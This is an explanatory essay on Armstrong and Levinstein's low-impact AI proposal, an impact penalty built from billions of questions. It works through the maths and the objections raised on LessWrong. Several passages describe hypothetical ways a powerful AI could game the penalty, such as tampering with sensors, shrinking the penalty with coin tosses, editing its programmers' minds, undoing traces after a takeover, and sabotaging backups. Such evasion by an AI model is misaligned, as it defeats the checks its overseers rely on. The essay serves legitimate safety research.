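# Twenty billion questions: Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of an AI's impact

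## What problem was the measure meant to solve?

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an artificial intelligence changes the world. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using this number to penalize an AI for the changes it causes, in the hope that even a very capable system will do its task and leave nearly everything else alone. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented an early and fairly detailed version in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015). One of the measures they sketch describes the world by the answers to billions of coarse questions, and compares how likely those answers are if the AI runs with how likely they are if it never starts. The paper is purely theoretical and consists of definitions and thought experiments, with no code or trials.

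Armstrong and Levinstein's paper opens with three instructions that sound harmless: "make paperclips", "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak AI would probably carry them out as intended. It would improve a production line, sort incoming messages, or look for compounds that attack cancer cells and spare the rest. A very powerful AI has more ways to comply. It could take control of the Earth's resources to mass-produce paperclips, then set out to colonise other planets for their metal. It could shut down the internet to stop spam from reaching the account. It could kill the patient and destroy every cell in her body, including the cancerous ones.

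The paperclip case is slightly worse than the other two because a naive paperclip goal, under which more clips are always better, requires the conquest. Shutting down the internet is compatible with filtering spam but not required for it.

### A list of harms or a limit on change

The standard remedy is to write down what the instruction left out. Designers add "and don't kill anyone, or inadvertently cause their deaths", and as the AI grows more capable they add clauses about imprisonment, happiness, perceived liberty and free will. The "Friendly AI" approach, as Armstrong and Levinstein describe it, is to specify these safety components in as much detail as possible. Other approaches have the AI learn them from feedback.

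Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known list of this kind, and the philosopher John Danaher uses them in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) to show how such lists fail. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. People come to harm all the time, so a robot with enough power might put everybody into an artificial coma to prevent this. A better definition of "harm" could count comas as harm, but that would fix only this one case. Danaher thinks every known moral rule has counterexamples like this. Humans recoil from them because they share background intuitions that an AI may lack.

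Armstrong and Levinstein reason that an AI that changes very little cannot have done much of what a list of forbidden actions would rule out, so they don't write the list. Such an AI makes a few more paperclips, filters a few more messages or kills a few cancer cells, and takes no other disruptive action.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why that should be easier. Deciding which features of the world matter means spelling out human values, which are complicated and easy to get slightly wrong. Counting how many features an action disturbs might have a simple core that a designer could write down or an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of forbidden actions also permits whatever its designers forgot to include, and an AI that gains new abilities gains new ways to do things nobody thought to forbid.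 Yudkowsky imagines an AI ordered to paint every car pink. It uses self-replicating nanomachines, which keep replicating after the last car is painted. A designer who penalizes large side effects in general would not need to foresee this particular one.

Yudkowsky presents this as a hope, since nobody had yet stated the simple core. Danaher raises a related worry, that the AI's idea of a small impact has to match ours. I don't think that is fatal, because a rough match on "small" may be much easier to get than a precise match on "good", but people still have to judge which changes count.

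In an October 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong had already argued against relying on the apparently simpler fix of giving the AI a limited target, such as ten paperclips, and letting it stop there. A satisficer is an agent that settles for a good-enough expected result, while a maximiser always takes the best available. Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser.

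Armstrong added a pointer in the post to an example from a commenter, BruceyB. Sally the satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight clips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she turns them down. As a satisficer she will take the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5 clips on average, which is below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, because she would then hold out for the ten and expect nine on average.

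Other commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change anything. That seems right, and it limits the argument. But asking for less still has a problem, because a satisficer accepts a drastic plan that reaches the target as readily as a modest one. Giving no value to clips beyond the tenth creates a different problem. The AI can never be quite certain that it has made ten, so it may use vast resources to recount them. The AI still needs a reason to prefer the modest plan to the drastic one.

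### The task minus the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein's framework adds that cost in one line:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's task, written as a utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a score). R is the penalty, a number that grows with the AI's impact. The penalty weight μ sets how much a unit of impact counts against a unit of success, and choosing it is itself a hard problem. U is the total, and the AI picks whatever it expects to make U largest. Armstrong and Levinstein see the equation's readability as a side benefit, because the goal can stay simple and the intent of the penalty is clear.

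This works only if u has an upper bound. Otherwise the AI could accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain on the task. Armstrong's February 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, uses the example of a paperclip-maker whose utility rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. The penalties and clip counts below are invented to show what the cap does.

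| Plan | Paperclips | μR | U without a cap | U with u capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the factory normally | 990 | 10 | 980 | 980 |
| Seize the planet's steel | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,999,000,000 | −999,000 |

Without the cap, seizing the steel is the higher-scoring plan by a factor of about a billion. Raising μ would only postpone the problem, since a bigger seizure could outweigh the bigger penalty. The cap makes the same plan score far below doing nothing.

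A reply in the comments under the 2012 post makes the general argument that if u runs from 0 to 1, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected penalty is above 1, because it can always do nothing instead. This protects people only if every dangerous plan carries a penalty that large, so bounding u makes safety depend on how R is defined.

Armstrong and Levinstein add a second condition, that a score close to the maximum should not be too difficult to reach. The table shows why. If normal factory work yielded only 50 clips, a more drastic plan could still earn up to 950 more points. They set no general upper limit on R, but a particular formula for R can have one, as their formula for the billions of questions does.

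### A switch that can fail

To measure the AI's effects, R needs a baseline world to compare them with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI never successfully starts. Armstrong's approach was to make the AI's absence a real physical possibility. He had warned in a February 2013 post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, that asking a working AI to imagine its own absence instead was "asking for trouble".

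In the 2015 version, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas. The signal almost always gets through, an event labelled X. Very occasionally the gas blocks it and the AI stays off, which is labelled ¬X ("not X"). For any statement A about the future, such as that wheat prices will rise next year, the AI can make two forecasts: P(A | X), the probability of A given that the signal arrived, and P(A | ¬X), the probability given that it did not. If the two are close for everything that matters, the AI has had a low impact. A further formula combines the gaps for billions of answers into a single R.

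The small chance of failure is there for a mathematical reason. By definition,

P(A | ¬X) = P(A and ¬X) / P(¬X)

and if the signal could never fail, the denominator would be zero and the baseline forecast would have no meaning. Any chance above zero will do, however, because the conditional forecast does not depend on how likely the condition is. The designers can therefore make failure as rare as they like and still get to use the machine they built.

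Armstrong (2010) had used the same trick for another purpose in *Utility indifference*, which considers an AI whose operators keep explosives ready in case it turns on them. He tied the detonation to a random event, also called X, and adjusted the AI's utility function so that both outcomes of X were worth the same to it. The AI then gains nothing by tampering with the detonator. He preferred a quantum measurement for X, partly because an AI that became certain of the outcome beforehand would have to divide zero by zero.

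P(A | X) is the probability the AI would assign to A after learning that the signal arrived, which can differ from the signal's causal effect on A. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein grant that a causal or counterfactual comparison may be preferable, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The noisy gas helps here, much as random assignment helps in a drug trial. If the fluctuation that blocks the signal is unrelated to wheat or elections, learning about it gives no information about them except through what the AI goes on to do. How people would react to a failed switch-on is a separate complication.

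Armstrong and Levinstein also put their AI in a sealed box, so that people cannot see whether it is on. In most writing on AI safety, boxing means confining an AI so that it cannot reach the world, but Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the penalty to restrain the AI. If reporters watched the launch, the worlds with X and with ¬X would differ at once in their headlines, and soon in their research budgets, whatever the AI chose to do. The penalty would then be large for every plan and could not steer the AI towards the careful ones. When the box hides the AI, any visible difference between the two worlds has to come from the AI's decisions.

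Armstrong's earlier posts make the point more vividly. In *Reduced impact AI*, from November 2013, the AI gets a room "to give it some privacy", with enough tools inside to do whatever it likes. After an hour the operators overwrite its mind and give the room "a vigorous shake". The February post surrounds the box with a chaotic cloud of antimatter to scramble small traces, not to hold the AI in. Armstrong tells readers to assume that the AI could easily get out and spread across the universe, so the design succeeds only if the AI's score gives it no reason to do so.

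### From twenty million questions to twenty billion

The idea of comparing worlds with and without the AI began with an observation about chess. Someone playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can say little about how the game will go but knows who will win. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong generalized from this that the most important fact about a superintelligent AI is what it is trying to achieve. Conversely, an AI has a reduced impact if its goal is hardly worth knowing, because the world would look much the same without it. He wanted a powerful AI that changed little because it would give people time to correct errors and improve security, and might even help them build a friendlier successor.

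In the post, Armstrong asked for help and offered several half-formed measures for readers to improve. Under the heading "Twenty (million) questions", he suggested tracking a huge number of unrelated quantities, including the GDP of every country, the price of tickets to travelling circuses, the pesticides used on strawberries and the number of lolcats (captioned cat pictures) viewed each minute. The switch was more elaborate then. A "master" AI wrote the source code for a "disciple", and the random event determined whether the code survived transmission over a wire. By November 2013, the event simply turned the AI on, as it does in the paper.

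The questions were not Armstrong's favourite idea at first. A year after the request for help, he said the most promising of its ideas was to check how much knowing only that the AI was on helps predict the future. In a November 2013 post he described another test, which was whether a smarter AI examining the world fifty years later could tell that the first AI had ever existed. The 2015 paper includes all of these ideas in some form and presents the questions first.

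Armstrong noted in February 2013 that Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute, had another name for the general approach, "domesticity". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the word to a wider readership in 2014. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* quotes his argument that specifying good behaviour for the world in general means settling every trade-off that could arise, while specifying it for one situation might be feasible. He therefore suggests motivating the AI to confine itself to "acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". His usual example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

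Domesticity and an impact penalty overlap, but domesticity limits what the AI is concerned with, while an impact penalty discourages the changes it makes. An AI with narrow concerns can still change a great deal. An oracle, for example, might acquire vast computing resources to be sure that its answers are correct. A participant in *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group's session on that chapter, was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity the easier route, given his warning that an AI told to make exactly ten paperclips might fill the universe with computing hardware. A penalty on change at least targets that hardware directly.

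Armstrong and Levinstein's draft is dated 2015 and appeared on arXiv in May 2017. Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, introduced it that month in one line as a write-up of "the various ideas we've had". The heading had changed from millions to billions by then.

The heading borrows from the parlour game in which one player thinks of something and the others try to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. Each well-chosen question halves the possibilities, so twenty can tell apart 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different things. Armstrong and Levinstein's questions identify a state of the world in the same way, by the answers, although many of the answers are quantities. A good player uses as few questions as possible, but the designers of a low-impact AI want far more than they need to identify the world, on subjects as unrelated as they can find, so that an AI cannot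 remake the world without changing some of the answers.

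## How do billions of questions become one penalty?

Everything an AI does moves the particles around it, and the disturbance spreads. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong gives the example of a plant in his back garden. If it had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. He thinks the same would happen if he just thought of the wrong name for the plant. An AI can't avoid this by doing nothing, because even an idle AI leaves particles in different places than if it didn't exist.

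A world described down to the last atom either contains a running AI or doesn't. Its probability is practically zero given ¬X (the switch-on signal fails) if it does, and practically zero given X (the signal arrives) if it doesn't. If the designers added up the differences between these two probabilities across all such worlds, the total would be the same for an AI that made ten paperclips as for one that dismantled the planet, so using it as the penalty would give the AI no reason to prefer making ten paperclips.

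Armstrong and Levinstein get around this by coarse-graining. They group worlds that differ only in details people choose to ignore, then compare the probabilities of the groups. For example, people can ignore whether the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be, but not whether the AI escapes and eliminates everyone.

### From questions to cells

The groups come from questions about the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The questions are deliberately varied because an AI that quietly took Io apart for raw materials might leave share prices unchanged for a while, but it would change the answer about Io.

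Many of the answers are quantities, so the designers have to sort them into bins. Air pressure might go into bins one hectopascal wide, so that readings of 1,008.2 and 1,008.4 count as the same answer. The paper specifies only "a sensible binning" and leaves the designers to work out how wide the bins should be. Very fine bins bring back the original difficulty, because hardly any two worlds would have the same answer to every question, and very wide ones could hide a real change.

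The list of answers that a world w gives to all the questions is its world vector, V_w. With three yes/no questions, one world's vector might be (yes, no, yes). Every world with that same vector belongs to the same cell. A cell can contain worlds with a running AI and worlds without one, so its probability can be above zero in both cases, and the comparison finally makes sense. Ideally, every cell would be exactly as likely given X as given ¬X. The penalty is the largest departure from that ideal:

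R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For each possible list of answers, the AI forecasts how likely the list is if the signal starts the AI and how likely it is if the signal fails. R is the largest difference between the two forecasts for any list, ignoring the sign. The questions only define the cells, and the AI works from its own forecasts, so nobody has to measure the air pressure.

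Each extra yes/no question doubles the number of cells, because it splits each cell in two. Three questions give eight cells and thirty give about a billion. Around 270 questions give more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe, and 20 billion give a number of cells with about six billion digits. Armstrong and Levinstein find this growth encouraging because a harmful plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once, so they expect each added question to make such a plan harder to find. Whether that follows depends on how R combines the questions.

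### Which questions qualify

The designers have to leave out questions that would spoil the comparison, such as how much electricity the AI itself consumes, which will differ between X and ¬X whatever the AI does. They can use the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to stand out from normal fluctuations. Armstrong's July 2015 post *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* covers a less obvious case, in which one variable combines events that barely depend on X with events that depend on it heavily. He requires that no variable split into natural parts that vary more between X and ¬X than the whole does. The question "Did it rain in Oslo, or did the AI's cooling fan run?" would fail that test.

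The questions do not need exact definitions, however. The designers could define the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange as whatever signal comes down one particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing. That doesn't matter to Armstrong and Levinstein, because the signal still sorts worlds into cells, and it does so in the same way whether the AI is on or off. Bad wording is less dangerous here than in a ban on "harm", where it can permit something terrible. It only turns a question about share prices into a question about something else, and with billions of questions, the designers can tolerate a few like that.

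Armstrong had defended this in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, using the example of the amount of iron in the atmosphere. A slightly wrong definition of "iron" will still work as long as it picks out something that a misbehaving AI would change. This seems right for individual questions, but choosing the whole set is harder and may depend on human values after all.

### Small cells, small penalties

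Suppose we calculate R for three yes/no questions whose answers, if the AI stays off, are like independent tosses of a fair coin. Each of the eight cells has a probability of 0.125. If the AI raises the chance of "yes" on the first question to 51%, the four cells that begin with "yes" rise to 0.51 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1275, and the other four fall to 0.1225. Every gap is 0.0025, so R = 0.0025.

If the AI instead fixes all three answers, one cell's probability rises to 1 and the others fall to 0. The biggest gap is 1 − 0.125, so R = 0.875. So far the formula works as intended, giving larger changes larger penalties.

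With thirty questions, R gives a tiny penalty for a large change. Each cell starts with a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or roughly one in a billion. Suppose the AI forces one answer to "yes" and leaves the other 29 to chance. Half the cells double in probability and the other half drop to zero, so half of the total probability has moved. But each cell has changed by only 2⁻³⁰, and R is the size of that single change. The penalty is less than a two-millionth of the penalty for the 1% nudge with three questions.

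In the 2012 comments, Armstrong had insisted on the opposite, that one deviating question should be enough to set off the penalty. He compared the alternative to a guard who reports that every camera is clear except camera five, which is broken for some reason.

The same arithmetic allows a more alarming case. If the AI takes complete control of 20 billion answers but lets coin tosses decide thirty of them, the most likely cell has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, and R is again about one in a billion. The AI could arrange this on purpose by tossing thirty coins.

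Fair coins simplify the arithmetic, but the same problem arises when the answers are much more predictable. If 20 billion independent questions each had a 99.9999% predictable answer, the likeliest cell would still have a probability of only about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶. R can never exceed the probability of the likeliest cell, with or without the AI, so it can be large only when somebody could guess the complete list of answers. The exponential growth in cells was meant to constrain the AI, but it shrinks the penalty to almost nothing.

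Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as only one formula that could work, and add that "softer" versions might too. The fault is in the formula, so the same questions could be used with a different one.

### Adding up the gaps

The 2012 post instead summed the differences over all the cells. Half of that sum is a standard quantity called the total variation distance, as defined in Kontorovich's (2024) *On the tensorization of the variational distance*. It runs from 0 to 1. Forcing one answer out of thirty gives 0.5, and controlling all but thirty out of 20 billion gives practically 1, so under this measure the AI can't hide a large change by spreading it over many cells.

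The total variation distance also measures how well an observer who sees all the answers, and starts from even odds, could guess whether the AI was on. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* that this distance determines the lowest error rate any guesser can achieve. At a distance of 0, the observer can do no better than a coin toss. At 0.5, the best guesser is right 75% of the time, and at 1, always.

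Unfortunately, a very large number of negligible changes can together give that observer strong evidence. If the AI moves each of 20 billion fair, independent answers from a 50% chance of "yes" to 50.001%, a shift of 0.00001, the expected number of yeses rises by 200,000 from 10 billion. That rise is 2.8 times the count's standard deviation, which is about 71,000. An observer who guesses "on" whenever the count exceeds the midpoint of the two expected counts will be right about 92% of the time, and the halved sum is 0.84.

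No single answer has changed enough for anyone to care, yet a complete takeover could add only another 0.16 to the penalty. A lemma in *Convergence Rates of Markov Chains on Spaces of Partitions* (2012) shows that, in general, the distance approaches 1 as the number of questions grows, if the shift in each answer stays clearly larger than one divided by the square root of that number. For 20 billion questions, that threshold is about 0.000007.

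The distance is even more sensitive to changes in nearly certain answers. Kontorovich compares two sets of n questions in which the probability of every answer shifts by 1/n. If the answers were certain to be "no" before the shift, the distance is at least 0.63, however large n is. If they were close to 50–50, it is at most one over the square root of n, which for 20 billion questions is again 0.000007. A question about Io's rotation could therefore count far more than one about a close election.

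The AI would also have to estimate this sum without writing out every term, because it has one term for each cell. For independent yes/no questions, *TV between Bernoulli products, up to constants* (Smirnov, 2026) replaces the sum with a single integral that is accurate to within a constant factor. But real answers depend on one another. Shanghai share prices, for example, are tied to thousands of other things a designer might ask about.

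### One question at a time

A simpler rule sets the penalty to the largest gap in any single answer, which is close to how Naiff and Goel (2023) restate the measure in *Low-impact agency*. Forcing one answer then gives a penalty of 0.5, however many other questions there are, and shifting every answer by 0.00001 gives a penalty of 0.00001. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate their approach with a box that the AI has to stay inside, where each of the many dimensions is a variable. This rule arguably fits that illustration better than their own formula does.

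However, the rule misses changes in how answers are correlated. Suppose thirty countries hold independent elections, each an even contest between left and right. The AI tosses one coin and rigs all thirty elections to match it. Each country still has a 50% chance of going either way, so the largest gap in any single answer is zero. The printed formula is much better at detecting this change, because the probabilities of two cells (all left and all right) have each risen from one in a billion to one half.

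| What the AI does | Largest gap in a cell (printed R) | Half the summed gaps | Largest gap in one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves one of 3 answers to 51% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fixes all 3 answers | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Fixes one of 30 answers | 0.0000000009 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Makes 30 answers agree, by one coin toss | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0 |
| Shifts each of 20 billion answers by 0.00001 | almost 0 | 0.84 | 0.00001 |

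Designers could fix the election case by adding a question about whether the same side won everywhere. But they would have to think of that question, and 20 billion questions form 2 × 10²⁰ pairs and far more triples.

Armstrong used ratios instead of differences for a related purpose in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, which requires each combination of values to be at most 100 times, and at least a hundredth, as likely given X as given ¬X. Ratios do not shrink as the number of combinations grows. An AI that forces one of thirty answers makes half the combinations impossible, which breaks the rule. But small ratios compound. If the AI nudges about 230 independent fair answers to 51% "yes", the combination in which they all come out "no" becomes less than a hundredth as likely as before, which also breaks the rule.

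### What a penalty of at most 1 requires

The printed formula for R subtracts one probability from another, so R cannot exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein call it unbounded in general. The penalty can therefore never exceed μ, whatever the AI does to the world.

In the earlier example, the paperclip-maker's utility stops rising at a thousand clips. If a normal factory run yields 990 clips at almost no penalty, a takeover can add only ten more, so a μ a little above 10 would deter any takeover for which R is close to 1. If no modest plan works, a takeover is worth 1,000 more than doing nothing, so μ has to exceed 1,000. But if the AI leaves thirty answers to chance, the μ needed in each case rises about a billionfold. The designers would have to choose μ without knowing which of these cases applied.

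### Answers under the AI's control

Armstrong conceded from the start that the questions were not foolproof. In theory, the AI could take over the cosmos while keeping every country's GDP and the number of lolcat views close to what they would have been. More plausibly, he wrote in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, it could keep the readings the same by interfering with how GDP and lolcat views are reported to it. Even accurate measurements might put worlds that people would find very different into one cell, or separate worlds that people would consider virtually identical. For example, a world where no people are left but scripts still load the cat pictures at the usual rate would be in the same cell as ours on the lolcat question.

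Armstrong's remedies were to add more measurements and estimate each in several ways, or to give the AI a good enough model of the world that its beliefs would be about GDP itself. Commenters doubted that the second remedy would work. They argued that a program works from sensor readings, and that an AI can tamper with the sensor or with its own beliefs about the reading. Armstrong agreed that the method would probably fail without a decent model of the world, but he thought it was easier to define physics and position for an AI than to define human values.

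He also argued that, faced with a few million varied constraints, he wouldn't know where to start looking for a loophole. One commenter replied with the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no flaws, or so complicated that it has no obvious flaws. Armstrong called this a good point, but held that the lack of an obvious flaw was still some evidence, and suggested testing the idea on toy problems. Later in the thread, someone guessed that a person three standard deviations more intelligent than the designers would find a loophole on about 1% of attempts, and so within a year if each attempt took a few days. The figures are invented, but a superintelligent AI would presumably have a much bigger advantage over the designers.

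Armstrong and Levinstein grant that an extremely powerful AI could gain control of the world and set the answers to whatever it liked. By 2015 the more specific hope was that the questions would catch such an AI before it began sweeping changes. Because the AI calculates R while it is still choosing a plan, a plan that disturbs the answers in its first week carries a penalty even if everything looks normal a year later.

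This works only if some of the questions are about the first week. In the 2012 comments, Armstrong proposed taking the largest penalty at any moment, so that the AI could not take over the world and then remove the traces. The printed formula does not include time, so the designers would have to write dates into the questions. The early steps of a takeover would also have to change at least one answer, and a patient AI could look for steps that change none.

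### Measures without the questions

Armstrong and Levinstein sketch three other definitions of R. One measures how important it is to know X. It uses a large set of utility functions, ideally including something close to everything humans care about, and a large set of facts about the world. For every function and every selection of facts, the AI compares the expected utility given X with the expected utility given ¬X, and R is the largest difference. The designers have to exclude any utility function that cares directly about whether the AI was on.

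Another definition equates low impact with being undetectable. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The AI imagines a far more capable version of itself examining a random sample of all the data in the world, perhaps fifty years on. R is the smallest share of the data at which one of the two hypotheses, AI on or AI off, is expected to fit the sample more than ten times better than the other. The printed definition is backwards. An AI that rebuilt the planet would be detectable in a tiny sample and have an R near zero, while a discreet one would have a high R, so subtracting μR would favor conspicuous AIs. Defining R as one minus that share would fix the error. Armstrong's 2013 version in *Reduced impact AI* had the sign right, since its penalty increased with the evidence for the AI's existence.

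The remaining definition compares only the overall shapes of the two forecasts, such as their averages, spreads and peaks. A powerful AI pursuing a goal would tend to narrow the range of possible futures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual tool for comparing probability distributions, fails on exact worlds because it becomes infinite when one forecast allows a world that the other rules out, and every world allowed under X is ruled out under ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that measures with an upper limit might work instead. They also admit that an AI might optimise the world for its own goal and still produce a forecast with the right shape.

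## Can the penalty restrain a powerful AI and still let it do useful work?

When Armstrong asked for help with the idea in 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact* that the penalty would make an AI more dangerous. He called a huge penalty over the whole world "an obvious recipe for building something that will exert lots and lots of power", and predicted that the AI would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale. Anything the AI did would disturb the weather slightly, and the disturbance would grow until it changed many of the answers. The AI would then need enormous power to push them all back to what they would have been without it.

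He gave an example in which researchers ask an oracle whether a certain computer program ever halts. It answers yes. Seeing the answer makes one of the researchers sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realizes this, breaks out of its box and carefully destroys Florida in the way that looks most like a hurricane.

### Butterfly effects and forecasts

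Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Armstrong had thanked for help with the post, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but thought this objection failed. One of his replies was the bounded-task argument, that the AI would do nothing rather than incur a large penalty. In the 2012 design, doing nothing does incur no penalty, because a random event can erase the AI's output, and a blank output has the same consequences as an erased one, provided the operators burn all traces of the AI's reasoning.

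This works only if the answer to some question reveals the nanotechnology while it is still spreading, before the answers go back to what they were. Armstrong accepted this. He wanted quantities that are unpredictable after a small disturbance, somewhat predictable after a large one, and likely to change if the AI misbehaves, and he called that "a tall order".

Christiano's other reply was that most butterfly effects don't count as impact, because R compares the AI's forecasts. He imagined a hurricane that depends on a million small events, where changing any one of them changes the outcome. Suppose there are only a thousand besides the sneeze, and the AI predicts each with 99% confidence. Each uncertain event shrinks the sneeze's effect on the forecast by a factor of 0.98 (0.99 minus 0.01), so the sneeze changes the forecast chance of a hurricane by 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than two in a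 billion. The sneeze may in fact have spared Florida a hurricane, but the AI can't predict that, so it has nothing to correct. Real storms are messier, but Christiano argued that the reasoning still holds if they are sensitive enough to many uncertain inputs.

Armstrong's post already required the AI to estimate the probability of a group of worlds with the AI and then without it before subtracting. If it estimated the difference between the two actual worlds directly, it would find some hurricane striking somewhere else, and every plan would look drastic. Armstrong and Levinstein make the same point with an AI that cooks breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. They don't want this to count as high impact, since many minor effects could have swung an election that close.

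Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, conclude that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular dissipation dominates at such a tiny scale. But a powerful AI also affects people and markets, so defenders of the penalty can't rely on this result.

### Large effects that the AI can predict

The commenter wedrifid replied with a case that doesn't involve the weather. Researchers again ask whether a program halts, but this time the answer would prove a theorem. The oracle foresees that the theorem will lead to new applied physics, then to a new way of producing energy, and then to one of three futures, all far from the baseline. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would show how significant the answer is. The oracle concludes that it must minimize how much it changes, and the story ends with "BOOM!" Yudkowsky said this was close to the example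 he would have chosen. In his own version, the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

Christiano answered with a much narrower design. The penalty covers only the world outside the box for the next hour. The AI writes its answer in a protected part of memory, the operators destroy everything else after thirty minutes, and nobody reads the answer until the hour is up. The AI then has no reason to prevent the theorem from changing the world. Yudkowsky asked whether this was just an AI that cares about nothing beyond an hour, has a short output and gets blown up afterwards. As far as he could tell, none of the safety came from the impact measure. Christiano called the penalty a formal version of "stay in the box" and said he had only meant to show that chaotic effects weren't the problem. He doubted that anyone could define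 a low impact that still allowed useful tasks.

Christiano seems right about Florida, unless the oracle can predict how something as small as a sneeze would affect the atmosphere. Wedrifid's case is harder to dismiss, although Armstrong's design would let the oracle send a blank output without penalty.

The danger is greater after the AI has acted. Suppose it answers in good faith and learns a week later that its answer has had a large effect. If it recalculates R with its new beliefs, doing nothing now carries a large penalty, which it could reduce by undoing the change. Armstrong's "master" AI of 2012 took a single action, so it never faced this choice. Armstrong and Levinstein don't specify when a long-running AI would calculate R, and Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger if the AI keeps recalculating it.

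### Holding the world still

Yudkowsky's later article on Arbital describes what he calls stasis incentives, which are incentives for an AI to keep its impact down by stopping things from changing. An AI told to cure cancer with minimal impact might edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had done nothing. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. An AI painting cars pink might quietly install a weather-control system so that its next task won't disturb the weather.

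The weather example is a stronger objection to the kind of measure Yudkowsky describes just before it, which adds up how far things move from where they would have been, than to Armstrong and Levinstein's. If the AI controls the weather, the weather becomes predictable when the AI is on but stays unpredictable when it is off, so the two forecasts differ more and the penalty should rise. The example of the edited programmers is a more serious problem for their measure, because an AI may be able to predict people's reactions to it quite well.

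Yudkowsky also describes the opposite failure. If every action rearranges the atmosphere, an AI might face no extra penalty for sending a hurricane wherever it chose. Counting only foreseeable effects prevents that, but he worries that it might let an AI release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. With a question about the total number of deaths, the measure would count this harm, since the AI can foresee the total without knowing who will die.

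The timing of the questions also matters. One reader of *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, a related proposal that compares the world fifty years on, objected that an AI could run amok for 49 years and then spend the last year restoring its region to the forecast state.

### If the switch-on fails

So far we have assumed that the world without the AI is safe to imitate. But Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that if the signal fails, people will probably just try again. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and the operators press the switch on Monday, then again on Tuesday if nothing happens. Given ¬X, the AI then has a 99.9999% chance of starting a day late. If it would take over the world either way, nearly all the answers for the following year are the same under X and ¬X, so the takeover counts as low impact. A more reliable signal, which seemed to have no drawback,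 makes this problem worse because the second attempt is more likely to work.

A backup causes the same problem. In Arbital's version, which Yudkowsky credits to Armstrong, two AIs normally share a task, but either will do all of it if the other fails. Each reasons that the job would get done without it, so each counts its own impact as almost zero, even though their combined impact is very large. An AI might even build its own backup during one task and then treat itself as harmless during the next.

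One LessWrong user extended this to a series of AIs. If every AI in the series would destroy the world, each one's destruction counts as no change, because its successor would have destroyed the world anyway. The user considered switching on a different kind of AI after a failure, but if that kind is safe, the low-impact one is unnecessary, and if it isn't, the baseline is still a ruined world. Waiting before the second attempt doesn't obviously help either, because if the replacement would start three months later, both AIs could build a device that goes off after four.

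Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to make each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output. They cite Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability*, which explains how to make an AI act as if an event were more or less likely without giving it false beliefs. Doubling the utility of every outcome in which the event happens has the same effect on the AI's choices as doubling the odds of the event. Multiplying that utility by zero makes the AI choose as if the event will never happen.

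Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a backup will start. Plan A is 2 points better than plan B if it does and 10 points worse if it doesn't. Normally the AI prefers A, by 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88 points. If the designers multiply all utilities in the backup worlds by zero, only the second term, −0.1, remains, and the AI prefers B even though it still believes that the backup will start.

This is reliable only if the AI cannot affect whether the backup starts. If it can, it will favor whichever case now has the higher utility, and might sabotage the backup or help it start. The designers can add a constant that makes the two cases equal on average, but they need the AI's probability estimates to calculate it, and later events can make the cases unequal again. For example, an AI that doesn't care how a coin lands may start to care once somebody it dislikes has bet on heads. The designers also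 have to identify the other AIs in advance, and they would have to adapt the method because R isn't a utility function.

Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch for one problem and want a proof that no other problems remain. They write that repeated patching stops "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be long before the idea is safe.

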